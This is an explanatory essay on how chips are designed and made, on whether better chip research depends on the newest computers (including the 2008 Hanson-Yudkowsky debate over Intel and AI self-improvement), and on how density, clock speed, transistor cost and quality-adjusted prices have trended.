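# Does Better Chip Design Depend on the Newest Chips? The Evidence on Feedback and Diminishing Returns in Semiconductor Research

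## How chips are improved and where computers come in

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries electronic circuits. Its basic part is the transistor, a tiny switch. In the 1960s and 1970s, engineers sketched each layer of a chip by hand on graph paper, and technicians cut the shapes out of red film with craft knives, then shrank them photographically. A large AI processor of 2026 has 320 billion transistors, too many to draw by hand. Engineers now design chips on computers, which run on chips that were themselves designed on earlier computers.

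Better chips might therefore speed up the research that produces the next ones, but each improvement also seems to take more research than the one before. The size of the speedup depends on what engineers use computers for and how much of their time they spend on other things.

### From specification to working chip

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides the making of a chip into thirteen stages, many of which overlap. Work starts with a specification of the chip's purpose, speed, power consumption and cost. Architects then split the chip into blocks, such as processor cores and memory, and run rough simulations to compare sizes and arrangements.

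In the next step, logic design, engineers write code that describes what happens to the data at every tick of the chip's clock. In most large designs, only 20–30% of the code is new, and the rest comes from suppliers such as Arm or from earlier projects.

The team then verifies the design, which means checking, mostly by simulation, that it does what it should before anyone manufactures it. A program imitates the chip, feeds inputs to the imitation and compares the outputs with those of a reference model. Engineers can't write every test by hand, so they define which inputs are legal and let software generate millions of random cases within those limits. For some parts of the design, software can prove mathematically that a given fault never occurs, though such proofs become unmanageable on large arithmetic circuits. Simulating a whole chip is slow, so teams also load the design onto racks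 of reprogrammable chips, which run it about a thousand times faster. Programmers can then start an operating system on it months before the real chip exists.

Verification is the largest single part of chip design. The 604 participants in Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) spent roughly half of project time on it, and Wong and colleagues estimate that it takes up to 70% of the effort on some designs. A full round of tests on a complex chip can take thousands of processor core-hours.

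Once the logic is stable, engineers turn it into a layout using electronic design automation (EDA) software. The software translates the code into a list of logic gates (small groups of transistors that each perform one logical operation), positions each gate, and routes the wires between them. Moving a gate to shorten one wire may lengthen another, so engineers repeat placement and routing many times. According to *VeriLoC* (2025), a paper on predicting the quality of a design from its code, a complete pass through the design software takes months even for a large team. Finally, engineers check that every signal arrives on time and that the shapes in the layout follow the factory's rule manual, which can exceed 1,000 pages.

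Sending the finished design to the factory is called tape-out, a name from the days of magnetic tape. Mask makers then produce the masks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer. A set for the advanced chips of the late 2010s had 76 masks on average, each with a turnaround of nearly 12 days, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey* of mask makers. The factory prints and etches the layers onto a wafer, a round slice of silicon that holds many copies of the chip. Wong and colleagues' figures for this step range from eight weeks to four months, and EMSNow, a trade news site, gives up to 20 weeks for advanced processes.

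Finally, engineers test the chips that come back, and they usually find something wrong. In a 2026 Siemens survey, only 5% of respondents working on chip projects said their first silicon had worked, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens has an interest in the result because it sells verification software, but it recruited participants the same way both years, so the fall is probably real. When the first chips fail, engineers have to correct the design, pay for new masks and wait for the factory to make the chips again, which adds months.

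*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the whole process of developing a new leading-edge chip at 18 to 36 months and well over $400 million. A leading-edge chip is one made with the most advanced manufacturing process in volume production at the time. Krishna, Krishna and Chin present these figures as common knowledge in the industry, and their company sells an AI system meant to lower the cost. *Defying Moore* (*Communications of the ACM*) gives a typical timeline of about 18 months from logic code to working chip. Some schedules are much shorter. OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record (Futurum Group, *Jalapeño in Nine Months*).

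### Moore's law and the measures of progress

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. Ten years later he lengthened the period, and the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years became Moore's law. In *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, Flamm (2004) points out that the law describes only the number of transistors, so it could hold even if chips grew much larger and each transistor became more expensive.

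Making transistors smaller fits more of them on a chip and can lower the cost of each. Each new generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, has traditionally cut the length and width of a chip's features by about 30%. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is roughly 0.5, a transistor then takes up about half the area. If a new node arrives every three years and processing a square centimetre of silicon always costs the same, the cost of a transistor halves every three years, which Flamm calculates as a fall of 21% a year.

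The second assumption no longer holds. *Defying Moore* estimates that between the nodes called 12 nm and 3 nm, a transistor's area fell by 86% but its cost fell by only 50%, partly because a processed wafer became 2.6 times as expensive.

Names such as "5 nm" (nanometres, or billionths of a metre) distinguish one generation of chips from the next. Until the mid-1990s, the number matched the length of the transistor's gate, the part that switches the current, but it no longer measures any one feature. On a "5 nm" chip, neighbouring gates are at least 48 nm apart and neighbouring wires 36 nm, as the journalist Samuel K. Moore explains in *The Node Is Nonsense*.

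Transistor density, the number of transistors per unit of chip area, is a more informative measure. At 7 nm it is around 100 million per square millimetre. Density also depends on the type of circuit, because memory circuits pack more tightly than logic. A memory array made with the 5 nm process of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, reached 286 million per square millimetre. Densities from two manufacturers are comparable only if both counted the same kind of circuit.

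Buyers care more about price-performance, the number of computing operations per second that a dollar buys. Nvidia's flagship AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), but the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. Since it costs about six times as much, an H100 does about a hundred times as much computation per second as a P100.

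### Better designs and better processes

A gain like that comes from two kinds of work. Nvidia's engineers changed the design, and the factories that make its chips moved to finer processes. A better design gets more out of the transistors a factory can already make, while a better process gives every designer transistors that are smaller, faster or use less power.

Gordon Moore made an early attempt to separate the sources of progress. Between 1960 and 1975, the number of components on a chip grew about 65,000-fold. Moore attributed a factor of 32 to smaller features, a factor of 20 to larger chips, and the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", meaning tighter and more ingenious arrangements. By his estimate, much of the early progress came from something other than shrinking. His split doesn't quite match the one between process and design, since some of the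 cleverness concerned the devices themselves.

*Defying Moore* similarly separates the effects of process and design for recent AI chips. Moving an unchanged architecture from 12 nm to 3 nm fits about seven times as many transistors into the same area, but by the article's estimate it speeds up typical AI work by 2.9 times at most, partly because smaller transistors don't shorten the time spent waiting for data from memory. The article then keeps the process at 12 nm and changes the design. On average, its specialised chip, Galileo, trains neural networks 2.2 times as fast as Nvidia's 7 nm A100 and 1.1 times as fast as the 5 nm H100, though the H100 is faster at training the one language model in the comparison. The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain because Galileo exists only as a computer model, while the Nvidia figures come from real machines. Still, a good design can plausibly make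 up for using a process one or two generations older.

Designers use computers to simulate, check and lay out circuits, and to compare alternative designs that no one has time to build. Process engineers use them first for device simulation, known as TCAD, which computes from physics how a proposed transistor or manufacturing step will behave. One program simulates a sequence of manufacturing steps, such as depositing or etching a film, and predicts the resulting three-dimensional structure. A second program calculates how current flows through that structure. Engineers can then discard many bad ideas before they spend tens of millions of dollars on silicon experiments.

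Chipmakers also use computers for computational lithography. Fine patterns blur as light carries them from the mask to the wafer, so software calculates distorted mask shapes that will print as the intended pattern.

Developing a new manufacturing process relies on simulation at first, then increasingly on measurements from the factory. A manufacturer describes its process to chip designers in a design kit, a package of rules and models that goes through several versions. The earliest versions are based entirely on device simulation. Version 0.5 adds measurements from test wafers, and version 1.0, for which the process has been fully measured, is the first fit for production. The design kit for Intel's 18A process had reached version 0.3 by September 2022 and version 1.0 by July 2024, and the first processors made with 18A went on sale in January 2026.

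Engineers also develop chip designs and manufacturing processes together. They now judge a proposed process by simulating a complete chip made with it, then adjust the process to suit the chip. TSMC's largest customers work with the company to design their own gate layouts, and gain as much as 15% over the standard ones.

### Steady progress and diminishing returns

Research has diminishing returns when the same amount of it produces less and less improvement. Suppose 100 researchers needed two years to double the performance of chips, the next doubling took 200 researchers two years, and the one after that took 400. Chip performance would grow at a steady rate, but each researcher would contribute half as much to each doubling as to the one before. Economists define research productivity as the growth rate of chip performance or density divided by the research effort behind it. Progress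 stays steady as long as effort grows fast enough to offset the fall in productivity, and it slows when the money or the people run out.

Chip research can have diminishing returns even when computers help designers a great deal. Wong and colleagues report that chip complexity grows by roughly 50% a year, while the productivity of design teams, which owes much to better software, grows by about 20%. At those rates, the engineering effort needed for a new chip rises by a quarter every year (1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25) and doubles in about three years, even though the tools keep improving. These are round numbers, and complexity is not the same as performance.

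### Three questions in one

People who disagree about whether better chip design depends on the newest chips often have different questions in mind. One is whether chip research needs a lot of computing. Another is whether that computing must come from the newest chips or could come from more of the older ones. A third is whether better chips would make the research go faster.

An invented example shows how the answers can differ. A team has a project that lasts 80 weeks. Engineers write and correct the design for 60 weeks, the chip is in the factory for 12, and everyone waits for simulations to finish on the team's 100 computers for the other 8. The team can buy another 100 computers of the same model or replace all its computers with new ones that are twice as fast. The table gives the project's total length in each case.

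| What the team is waiting for | 100 older computers | 200 older computers | 100 newer computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of separate tests | 80 weeks | 76 weeks | 76 weeks |
| One long simulation that cannot be split up | 80 weeks | 80 weeks | 76 weeks |

For separate tests, the team needs plenty of computing but not the newest chips, because twice as many old computers work just as well. The long simulation needs little computing, since it uses one computer while the other 99 sit idle, but only a faster computer can shorten it. In either case, the new chips shorten the project by only 5%. Infinitely fast chips would shorten it by 10%, because the work done by people and the factory takes up the other 72 weeks.

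Older chips may be adequate for a task but still be an expensive way to do it. At the prices Epoch AI gives, buying enough P100s to match the computing power of one H100 would cost seventeen times as much as buying the H100, before electricity.

The example also treats computers purely as tools that engineers wait for. Engineers with faster machines may run more simulations instead of finishing sooner, which would improve the chip but leave the schedule unchanged. Computers may also take over some of the engineering. Nvidia says that adapting its library of ready-made gate layouts to a new process used to take eight engineers ten months and that a single graphics processor now does it overnight, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. Such savings would reduce the 60 weeks of engineers' work, so they could be far larger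 than any in the table. However, Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, says AI is still a long way from designing a processor by itself.

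## The dispute over whether Intel could have worked on ten-year-old computers

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts about how quickly an AI could improve itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the posts with some of the comments. Chipmaking came up as a possible precedent because engineers already use computers to design better computers. Yudkowsky thought this feedback was weak. A former Intel employee told him he was wrong, and other readers were still arguing about it four years later. None of them had data on Intel's research, so they relied on arguments and one person's experience.

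### Computers from 1998 and from 2018

Yudkowsky's post, *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), starts with an example about money. Someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond, which pays $500 a year, and spends the interest. His income rises to $100,500 and stays there. If he reinvested the interest, his income would grow at a compound rate. Yudkowsky suggested finding out which he does by giving him an unexpected $10,000 and watching his later income. It rises if he habitually invests half of any windfall, and hardly changes if he buys the same small bond every year regardless.

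Yudkowsky then applied the same test to Intel, with computers as the windfall. He asked how much longer the next generation of chips would take if Intel's engineers could use only 1998-era computers. He also asked how much Moore's law would speed up if they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could run programs on them but learn nothing from how they worked.

Yudkowsky assumed that a doubling normally takes eighteen months, a little faster than the usual version of Moore's law. He guessed that it would take about nineteen months with the old computers and seventeen with the 2018 machines. At that rate, ten years of improvement makes computers about a hundred times as powerful, so his guess implies that a hundredfold change in computing power would alter the pace by only about 6%. He thought it would be "way off base" to expect a doubling every 1.8 months with the 2018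 machines.

Yudkowsky thought Intel probably spent much less on computing than on salaries and factories, so he doubted that processor speed or the price of computing was holding back its research. In the comments, he added that engineers limited to 1998 hardware would link many machines into a cluster. Intel would then spend more on computers, he argued, but still only a small fraction of its income. He could therefore accept that chip design needs a lot of computing while denying that it needs the newest chips.

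Computing's small share of Intel's research budget is weak evidence that the company could have worked on ten-year-old computers. Suppose computing had been 1% of research spending. At 1998 prices, roughly a hundred times higher, the same amount of computing would have cost about as much as all of Intel's other research. Intel would probably have bought less computing and run fewer simulations. The budget argument works better for small changes in the price of computing than for the hundredfold change in the thought experiment.

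A pseudonymous commenter who claimed to have designed chips objected that nobody could simulate a chip like the "tera-scale" research processor, then one of the most complex designs around, on 1998 hardware. When Yudkowsky brought up clusters, the commenter retreated to saying it would be extremely difficult and carry a huge extra cost. This claim is more believable, but Yudkowsky could mostly accept it. He had already said he was worried about the case of simulating the physics of new chip technologies, and had asked anyone from Intel to correct him.

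### The testimony of Jed Harris

Jed Harris had worked at Intel, including two years in process engineering, where he ran the AI lab. In a comment under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he wrote that more computing power leads to faster progress: "Probably the relationship is close to linear, and the multiplier is not small."

Harris's main example was the search for critical paths. Signals have to pass through chains of gates and wires between one tick of a chip's clock and the next, so the slowest chain, called the critical path, sets the chip's top speed. Engineers find critical paths and check their fixes by simulating the physics of the circuit. The more accurate the simulation, the smaller the safety margin they have to leave and the faster the chip can run. Harris said the available computing power usually limited the simulation's accuracy, although engineers who understood the physics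 well enough could sometimes find a shortcut.

Another commenter, Phil Goetz, thought the real bottleneck was getting smaller transistors to work reliably, and that once Intel had done that, it could shrink an existing design and get a faster chip with almost no extra work. Harris disagreed because circuits behave differently at a smaller size. Different paths may become critical, and engineers can't entirely predict which, so even a shrunken copy of an old design needs new simulations.

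Harris also described a colleague who had worked out how to watch a chip in operation through a scanning electron microscope, because electric charges in the chip disturb the microscope's beam. He wrote software to control the microscope and the chip together and to handle the images, and used it to find the cause of serious manufacturing problems that nobody else had been able to diagnose. Harris considered this typical. Progress often depended on how quickly people could try new ways of modelling and measuring things, and powerful computers let them use programs that ran inefficiently but were easy to change.

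The story is good evidence that process engineers need computers. It is weaker evidence about whether they need new ones, since Harris didn't mention how powerful a computer the microscope required, or whether one a few years older would have been enough.

Harris directly contradicted Yudkowsky about clusters, saying that Intel couldn't generally make up for slower processors by using more of them. Programs that run well on many processors at once are hard to write and much harder to change, and few people have the skill. But Harris admitted that he didn't know how large the overall effect was, and Yudkowsky asked him for a rough guess.

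### Faster design, but not necessarily faster shrinking

Because Intel constantly renews its computers, Harris found it more natural to ask about a company whose machines were always ten years ahead of their time, or always ten years behind. He then answered that question separately for chip design and the manufacturing process.

Harris estimated that the speed of chip design would scale closely with computing power if Intel kept the same number of designers and tolerated the same number of bugs. Computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles hundreds of times faster. He thought this roughly fitted Intel's history. Chips had become hundreds of times more complex, but a design cycle still took about as long because more powerful computers handled the extra work.

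The estimate can't be right if it refers to the whole path from specification to working chip. An 18-month project that ran 200 times faster would be over in less than three days, but the factory alone takes weeks to make the first chips. The estimate is more plausible for the time people spend waiting for simulations. Harris is right that chips became far more complex without taking longer to design, but over the same period design software improved and, as another commenter pointed out to him, the industry hired many more researchers. His observation suggests that Intel could not have designed its 2008 chips on schedule with the computing power it had in 1998, but not that a hundred times as much computing would have made the schedule a hundred times shorter.

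He thought more computing would probably also help with the manufacturing process, but he had never been a process designer, and much of the work consisted of physical experiments that faster computers wouldn't speed up. He therefore assumed, "very conservatively", that computing power had no effect on it.

This assumption matters a lot because the manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip. If computing has no effect on process development, giving Intel computers from 2018 would not make transistor counts double any sooner. Harris's cautious estimate of the effect on Moore's law in the strict sense is even smaller than Yudkowsky's one month. Harris also considered that process development might speed up in proportion to computing, which would make the curve of Moore's law steeper, but he called that a very big "if".

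He expected the benefits to show up in the designs themselves. Intel would use easy simulation to try more radical ideas, such as chips without a central clock or circuits that use values other than 0 and 1. It would have little commercial reason to release hundreds of times as many versions of the same chip. Designers might also get more of the chip working at once, since only about a tenth of its devices changed state on any clock tick.

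Harris thought that with hundreds of times less computing, Intel's designers would have had to leave wider margins against timing errors and would have brought out new designs much more slowly. They would also have switched sooner to chips with several processor cores, because a single processor that used all the available transistors would have been too complicated to develop. A chip with many small, identical cores can contain as many transistors as a chip with one big core, so even then the lack of computing might have reduced performance more than the transistor count.

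Harris and Yudkowsky were thus partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky had asked how fast Moore's law would go, and he explained in the comments that he meant exponential improvement in any computing hardware, including disk space. Harris talked mostly about how good the designs would be. Both could be right if better computers barely change how fast transistors shrink but help designers get far more out of each generation of them. Such design gains can be large, as they were for the simulated Galileo chip.

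Harris was the only person in the exchange who could show that he had seen the work from inside, but his account is one person's memory of a former job. He was open about the limits of what he knew, saying that he didn't know what assumptions Intel's simulation software made by 2008 and probably couldn't have revealed them if he had. He had also spent part of his time at Intel running a lab for advanced software, where the value of computing would have been unusually easy to see. Senior Intel technologists later made a similar case in a commentary that HPCwire's *Moore's Law* (2016) introduced. They credited the company's growing use of high-performance computing with keeping Moore's law on track, though Intel sells processors for such computing.

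### Why progress continued when clock speeds stalled

Harris's answer surprised Yudkowsky, who wrote that he'd had no idea Intel depended so heavily on physical simulation. He also noticed a problem with Harris's claim that Intel relied on fast individual processors because software for many processors was so hard to write. By 2008 individual processors had almost stopped getting faster, and manufacturers were putting more cores on each chip instead. If Intel's research depended on the speed of a single processor, it should have been about to slow down, which raised the question of whether Harris expected that.

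Harris disagreed, replying that programmers had gradually learned to spread calculations over many cores. For fairly regular calculations, they could use dozens of cores with almost no loss of efficiency, and in many cases hundreds, which was more than any chip was likely to contain in the next few years. Intel could therefore keep most of the benefit of its growing computing power for about ten years. Engineers would have difficulty when they wanted to do something that broke the assumptions built into the software, such as simulating chips in a fundamentally new way. Rewriting a program at that level is always hard, and harder still when it runs on many cores. Harris wrote that advances requiring such a rewrite were fairly rare, but he couldn't predict when they would come or list past examples.

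Harris thus conceded a good deal to Yudkowsky. Replacing one 2008 computer would take roughly a hundred from 1998, a number within the range that Harris now considered workable in many cases. A large cluster of old machines might therefore have been enough for established kinds of simulation, though it would have cost more. The newest chips would have mattered most for new and frequently changing programs, like the one his colleague wrote for the microscope.

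Another reader was still unconvinced and argued that if the speed of single processors had been the bottleneck, the move to many cores should have changed the pace of progress. If parallel software was poor, Moore's law should have faltered. If it was good, Intel could have bought huge numbers of processors and moved ahead of Moore's law. Progress could have continued at the old pace only if parallel software improved at just the right speed, which the reader considered "an implausibly small window".

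In 2012, two people took up this objection in another online discussion. One argued that if Intel could speed up its research by running simulations on more computers, it would have spent heavily on computers and hired all the experts in parallel software it could find. The commenter didn't believe Intel had spent on that scale, and concluded that simulation did not set the pace of Moore's law.

The other participant replied that the timing was no coincidence, because Moore's law is a plan the whole industry shares. Companies decide years in advance when the next generation should be ready, then buy enough computing to meet the date. They don't buy much more, because extra computing would save only the time engineers spend waiting for simulations, perhaps 30% of the working day, and in a year or two the same money will buy machines twice as fast. When clock speeds stalled, chip designers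 turned to multiple cores and programmers followed, since both had a schedule to keep. Before that, they had little reason to bother, because waiting for faster processors was easier.

This explanation for the smooth curve is reasonable, but it makes the curve much less informative. If companies adjust their spending to meet a target, a shortage of computing may raise their costs without delaying their products. Yudkowsky made a similar suggestion in 2008, that Intel might spend whatever it took to reach a certain percentage improvement and no more. An Intel with ten-year-old computers might have hired more engineers, bought more machines and still delivered its chips nearly on time. The continued progress after clock speeds stalled is fairly good evidence that chip research did not depend on ever-faster single processors, but not that it could have managed without a growing amount of computing.

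The sceptic in the 2012 discussion also distinguished Intel as it was from an Intel without human engineers. Suppose each year of progress includes one month of unavoidable computer time for simulations. For a company of human engineers, that month is a minor delay. If computers did all the engineers' work instantly, only that month would remain. Progress would be twelve times faster, but the simulations would now be the main obstacle, and progress could go no faster without better computers.

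### A loop without an explosion

Yudkowsky had written his post partly to argue against Tim Tyler, a regular commenter. He attributed to Tyler the claim that Moore's law must already be recursive because chip engineers use computers. Tyler said he had never put it that way but was happy to defend the idea. In his view, each generation of technology helps people produce the next, and this is why progress is steady.

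Tyler agreed that Intel's chips have only a small direct effect on productivity inside Intel, but he thought Yudkowsky was measuring the wrong thing, because better chips also help Intel indirectly. They help the people who write its design software, the companies that make its other equipment, and everyone who puts useful information on the internet. Giving Intel's employees ten-year-old computers would not remove those benefits, so a fair test would have to take ten years of computing progress away from the whole economy.

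The industry's structure supports Tyler's point. Chipmakers buy design software, manufacturing machines and finished blocks of circuitry from other firms, which also use computers. But his version of the claim is much harder to test, because no part of a modern economy works without computers and so there is nothing to compare it with. It also doesn't predict acceleration. Tyler later endorsed another reader's summary of his position, which was that engineers used better and better computers throughout the history of Moore's law, so the trend already includes the effect of those computers. Someone who expects the trend to steepen needs an additional reason, such as computers taking over work that engineers used to do.

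Hanson thought Yudkowsky had not made clear what he meant by "recursion." It could mean accelerating growth, or it could mean a loop in which two things help each other grow, which doesn't have to accelerate. Yudkowsky answered with a formula. In an ordinary process, total output *y* depends only on elapsed time, *y = F(t)*. In a recursive process, the growth rate depends on the total so far, *dy/dt = F(y)*, as when an investor reinvests interest. Hanson replied that he saw no differential equations in the discussion of Intel, where Yudkowsky seemed to have gone back to asking whether one thing helps another.

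Yudkowsky then restated the question as whether much more or much less computing power would change Intel's progress tremendously or have "only small fractional effects". He had already contrasted Intel's engineers with imaginary researchers who run as software on their own chips and so would think faster with every new generation of chips. Hanson still wanted to know where a fractional effect ends and a tremendous one begins, and the exchange that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint stops there.

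Hanson's complaint was justified. Yudkowsky's guess implies that a hundredfold change in computing would change the pace of research by 6%, while under strict proportionality the pace would change a hundredfold. A company whose research ran twice as fast with a hundred times the computing would be far from both. How much the pace changes matters more than whether to call such a company recursive, which is a matter of taste.

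In *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*, a February 2014 guest essay on the writer Charlie Stross's blog, the novelist Ramez Naam used Intel as an example to argue against the idea that an AI might improve itself to godlike ability almost overnight. He did not reject smarter-than-human machines altogether, and told an interviewer in Gizmodo's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* that he fully believed they were possible. As SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) noted, he treated Intel as an existing example of a greater-than-human intelligence. Its people and computers together can do what no individual can, and they use Intel's chips to design better ones, yet the company has not grown explosively.

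Naam's general explanation was that problems get harder faster than the problem-solver improves. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes a follow-up essay in which Naam illustrated this with numbers. In the example, intelligence means the ability to do AI research, and a researcher at level 1 can build an AI at level 2. Difficulty rises with the square of the level, so level 2 is four times as hard to reach as level 1. An AI at level 2 can do twice as much work as the original researcher, but doubling the work raises the result by a factor of only about 1.4 (the square root of 2), so it builds a successor at level 2.8. That one builds a successor at 3.4. Each AI improves on its maker, but by a smaller amount each time, and the series never passes level 4.

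Gwern objects that the calculation assumes fixed resources, whereas a capable agent can get more computers. Naam's numbers leave out new hardware and the general speedup from Moore's law. The objection is especially strong for chipmakers, who can hire more engineers and buy more machines as their sales grow, and who get more computing for their money with each generation. Intel's history shows that a company can use its own chips to design better ones for decades without runaway growth. It can't show how strong the feedback was, because growth would be steady if better computers hardly helped, but also if they helped a great deal while each new generation of chips became much harder to develop.

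## How fast chips have improved, by different measures

The 2008 argument over Intel was about what might change the pace of Moore's law, which was treated as a steady trend. By then clock speeds had stalled while transistor counts kept rising, so the rate of progress depended on the measure. These rates have since diverged further. TSMC's plans imply that the density of its logic circuits will grow by about 6% a year from 2025 to 2028, while figures that Nvidia presented in 2024 imply that its AI chips had been improving by 138% a year.

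### Transistor density

From the 1970s to the mid-1990s, a new process node arrived about every three years. Memory makers used each one to introduce a chip with four times the capacity, equivalent to a doubling every eighteen months. Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, traces the eighteen-month version of the law, which Yudkowsky used, to this pattern. The interval then fell to about two years and stayed there until Intel introduced its 14 nm process in 2014. Intel's next node took about twice as long.

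In theory, each node halves the area of a transistor. In figures that Intel showed investors in 2015, the area fell by only 38% per node between 2002 and 2012, mainly because more complicated wiring needed room between the transistors. At that rate, density doubles about every three years. Flamm finds it odd that the area fell by exactly the same percentage at five nodes in a row, and suspects that Intel drew a trend line instead of averaging real chips.

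The gains have since become smaller. TSMC says its 7 nm process has three times the logic density of its 16 nm process, though a 10 nm node came between them. The main version of its 3 nm process (N3E) has 1.6 times the logic density of 5 nm, and 2 nm has 1.2 times that of N3E. TSMC began volume production at 5 nm in 2020 and at 2 nm in late 2025, so its logic density nearly doubled in a little over five years (1.6 × 1.2 = 1.9). The next full step, A14, should add just over 20% in 2028, and at that pace a doubling would take about eleven years. Yeap and Lin, engineers at TSMC, still describe 2 nm as a "full node" improvement, although it raises the density of a typical chip by only about 15%.

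That 15% is lower than the figure for logic because chips also contain memory and analog circuits, which shrink less. TSMC's estimates for a whole chip assume 50% logic, 30% memory and 20% analog, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*. Memory cells did not shrink at all between 5 nm and N3E, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A*. If the analog circuits didn't shrink either, a chip with this mix would have shrunk by only 19% (0.5/1.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.81), even though its logic was 60% denser. Memory has started to shrink again at 2 nm, where TrendForce, a market research firm, reports 11% more memory per square millimetre than at 3 nm.

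### Clock speed

Smaller transistors used to be faster too. Under Dennard scaling, a rule named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, a transistor 30% shorter could switch 40% more often on half the power, so existing programs ran faster without anyone rewriting them.

Flamm analysed the scores of Intel desktop processors on SPEC, a standard set of test programs. On integer tests, which include compiling code and compressing video, performance rose by 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, by 33% from 2000 to 2004 and by 17% from 2005 to 2016. Around 2004, chips became so dense and fast that manufacturers could no longer remove the heat cheaply, so they turned from raising clock speeds to adding cores.

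Clock speed doesn't measure the work a chip does in each cycle, which kept increasing. It also leaves out the extra cores, but even when testers used them by running several copies of the programs at once, Flamm found growth of only about 25% a year after 2005. The slower figure is the relevant one for a long simulation that engineers can't divide among processors.

Wiring has also become an obstacle to faster circuits. IRDS (2016), an industry roadmap, projected that circuits would become 22% faster per node up to 2030 if one ignored the wires, but only 9% faster with tightly packed wiring.

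### Cost per transistor

The cost of a transistor is the processing cost per unit area of silicon multiplied by the area the transistor takes up, adjusted for defective chips. If processing costs per unit area stay constant, Flamm's 21% annual fall in transistor cost with a new node every three years becomes almost 30% with a new node every two years.

Processing costs rose at each node, but every so often the industry moved to larger wafers, which brought the cost per area back down. The last such move was to 300 mm wafers in about 2002. Intel expected a move to 450 mm wafers at 22 nm, but that move never happened. According to Intel's 2015 figures, the cost of processing a given area rose 2.5-fold between 2002 and 2014, while the cost of a transistor fell to about a ninth, or by 17% a year.

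In 2012, Intel had given investors different figures, with transistor costs falling by about 30% a year in the early 2000s and by about 18% a year after 2007. The 2015 version put the earlier declines at only 12–18% and showed the fall speeding up at the newest nodes. Flamm thinks Intel had probably switched from the density of real chips to a theoretical density. Its later figures are therefore poor evidence that costs were falling faster.

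Chip designers who buy from contract manufacturers were much more pessimistic. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20 nm node and waited five years for a new process. Or-Bach reported that Milind Shah of Google told a conference in 2023 that the cost of a transistor had stopped falling at 28 nm and stayed flat since. Or-Bach had predicted this in 2014 and runs a company that promotes stacking circuits instead of shrinking them. Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM traced many charts of rising costs to one consultancy's model, according to the design software company Cadence.

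Costs have probably continued to fall rather than stayed flat. *Defying Moore* estimated that they halved between 12 nm and 3 nm. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated a fall of about 15% from 5 nm to 3 nm, which it called the weakest for a major process in over fifty years.

Part of the disagreement is about whether to count fixed costs. A set of masks cost $450,000–700,000 at 130 nm and $10–18 million at 14 nm. Spread over 5,000 wafers, the newer set adds $2,000–3,600 to each wafer, on top of roughly $6,000–10,000 for processing. Intel made hundreds of millions of processors a year, so masks added little to the cost of each. For a company making a product in small volumes, the same node could make each chip more expensive.

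At 2 nm, the cost per transistor may have stopped falling, even excluding the cost of masks. TechNode's *TSMC sets 2nm wafer price at $30,000* (2025) puts the price of a 3 nm wafer at $25,000–27,000, so a 2 nm wafer costs 10–20% more. With 15% more transistors per wafer, each transistor would cost between 4% less and 4% more. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) also mentions a rumour that puts the 3 nm price at $20,000, which would make each transistor 30% more expensive at 2 nm. These are reported prices and include TSMC's profit, so they don't measure what the transistors cost to make.

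### Prices adjusted for quality

Buyers care about what a chip can do, so economists try to track the price of a fixed level of quality. One way is to compare the prices of identical models from month to month. Another is to build a hedonic index, in which economists estimate how much buyers pay for features such as speed and memory, then calculate how the price of a fixed set of features changes. Flamm built a hedonic index from Intel's price lists for desktop processors. The table compares it with the official index from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

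| Period | Official index, change per year | Flamm's index, change per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2001 | −58% | −73% |
| 2001–2004 | −47% | −50% |
| 2004–2006 | −25% | −14% |
| 2006–2009 | −29% | −37% |
| 2009–2010 | −23% | −14% |
| 2010–2014 | −4% | −3% |

The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued in 2015 that the slowdown was an illusion. Around 2006, Intel had largely stopped cutting the list prices of older chips when new ones came out. The economists suspected that Intel gave customers private discounts on the older chips instead, which list prices wouldn't show. They therefore used only recently introduced chips, judged quality by benchmark scores, and found that prices still fell by about 40% a year between 2008 and 2012.

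Flamm used prices from online shops to test whether Intel had begun to discount older chips more heavily. If it had, shop prices should have drifted further below list prices as a chip aged. He compared the two for 163 processors between 2000 and 2010 and found no such change after 2006. He acknowledges that the test can't rule out secret deals with the largest computer makers. But Sawyer and So, two economists at the Bureau, repeated the 2015 analysis and found a much slower decline once they added the processors' features to the benchmark score.

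The evidence favours Flamm, so the decline in prices probably did slow, but this doesn't prove that technology slowed equally. Intel set out to raise its profit margins from about 2010, when its main rival AMD was weak, and may have kept some of the savings from better technology instead of cutting prices. Intel's margins probably aren't the whole explanation, because memory prices also stopped falling as quickly. They fell by more than 40% a year in the late 1990s but hardly changed between 2011 and 2016 on the Korean indexes, which cover most of the world's production.

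*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) used the official price index to estimate that performance per dollar improved by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 and by less than 10% a year after 2008. These figures are often quoted, but the first may be too low. The index fell by about 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, and a 48% lower price means 92% more performance per dollar (1/0.52 = 1.92).

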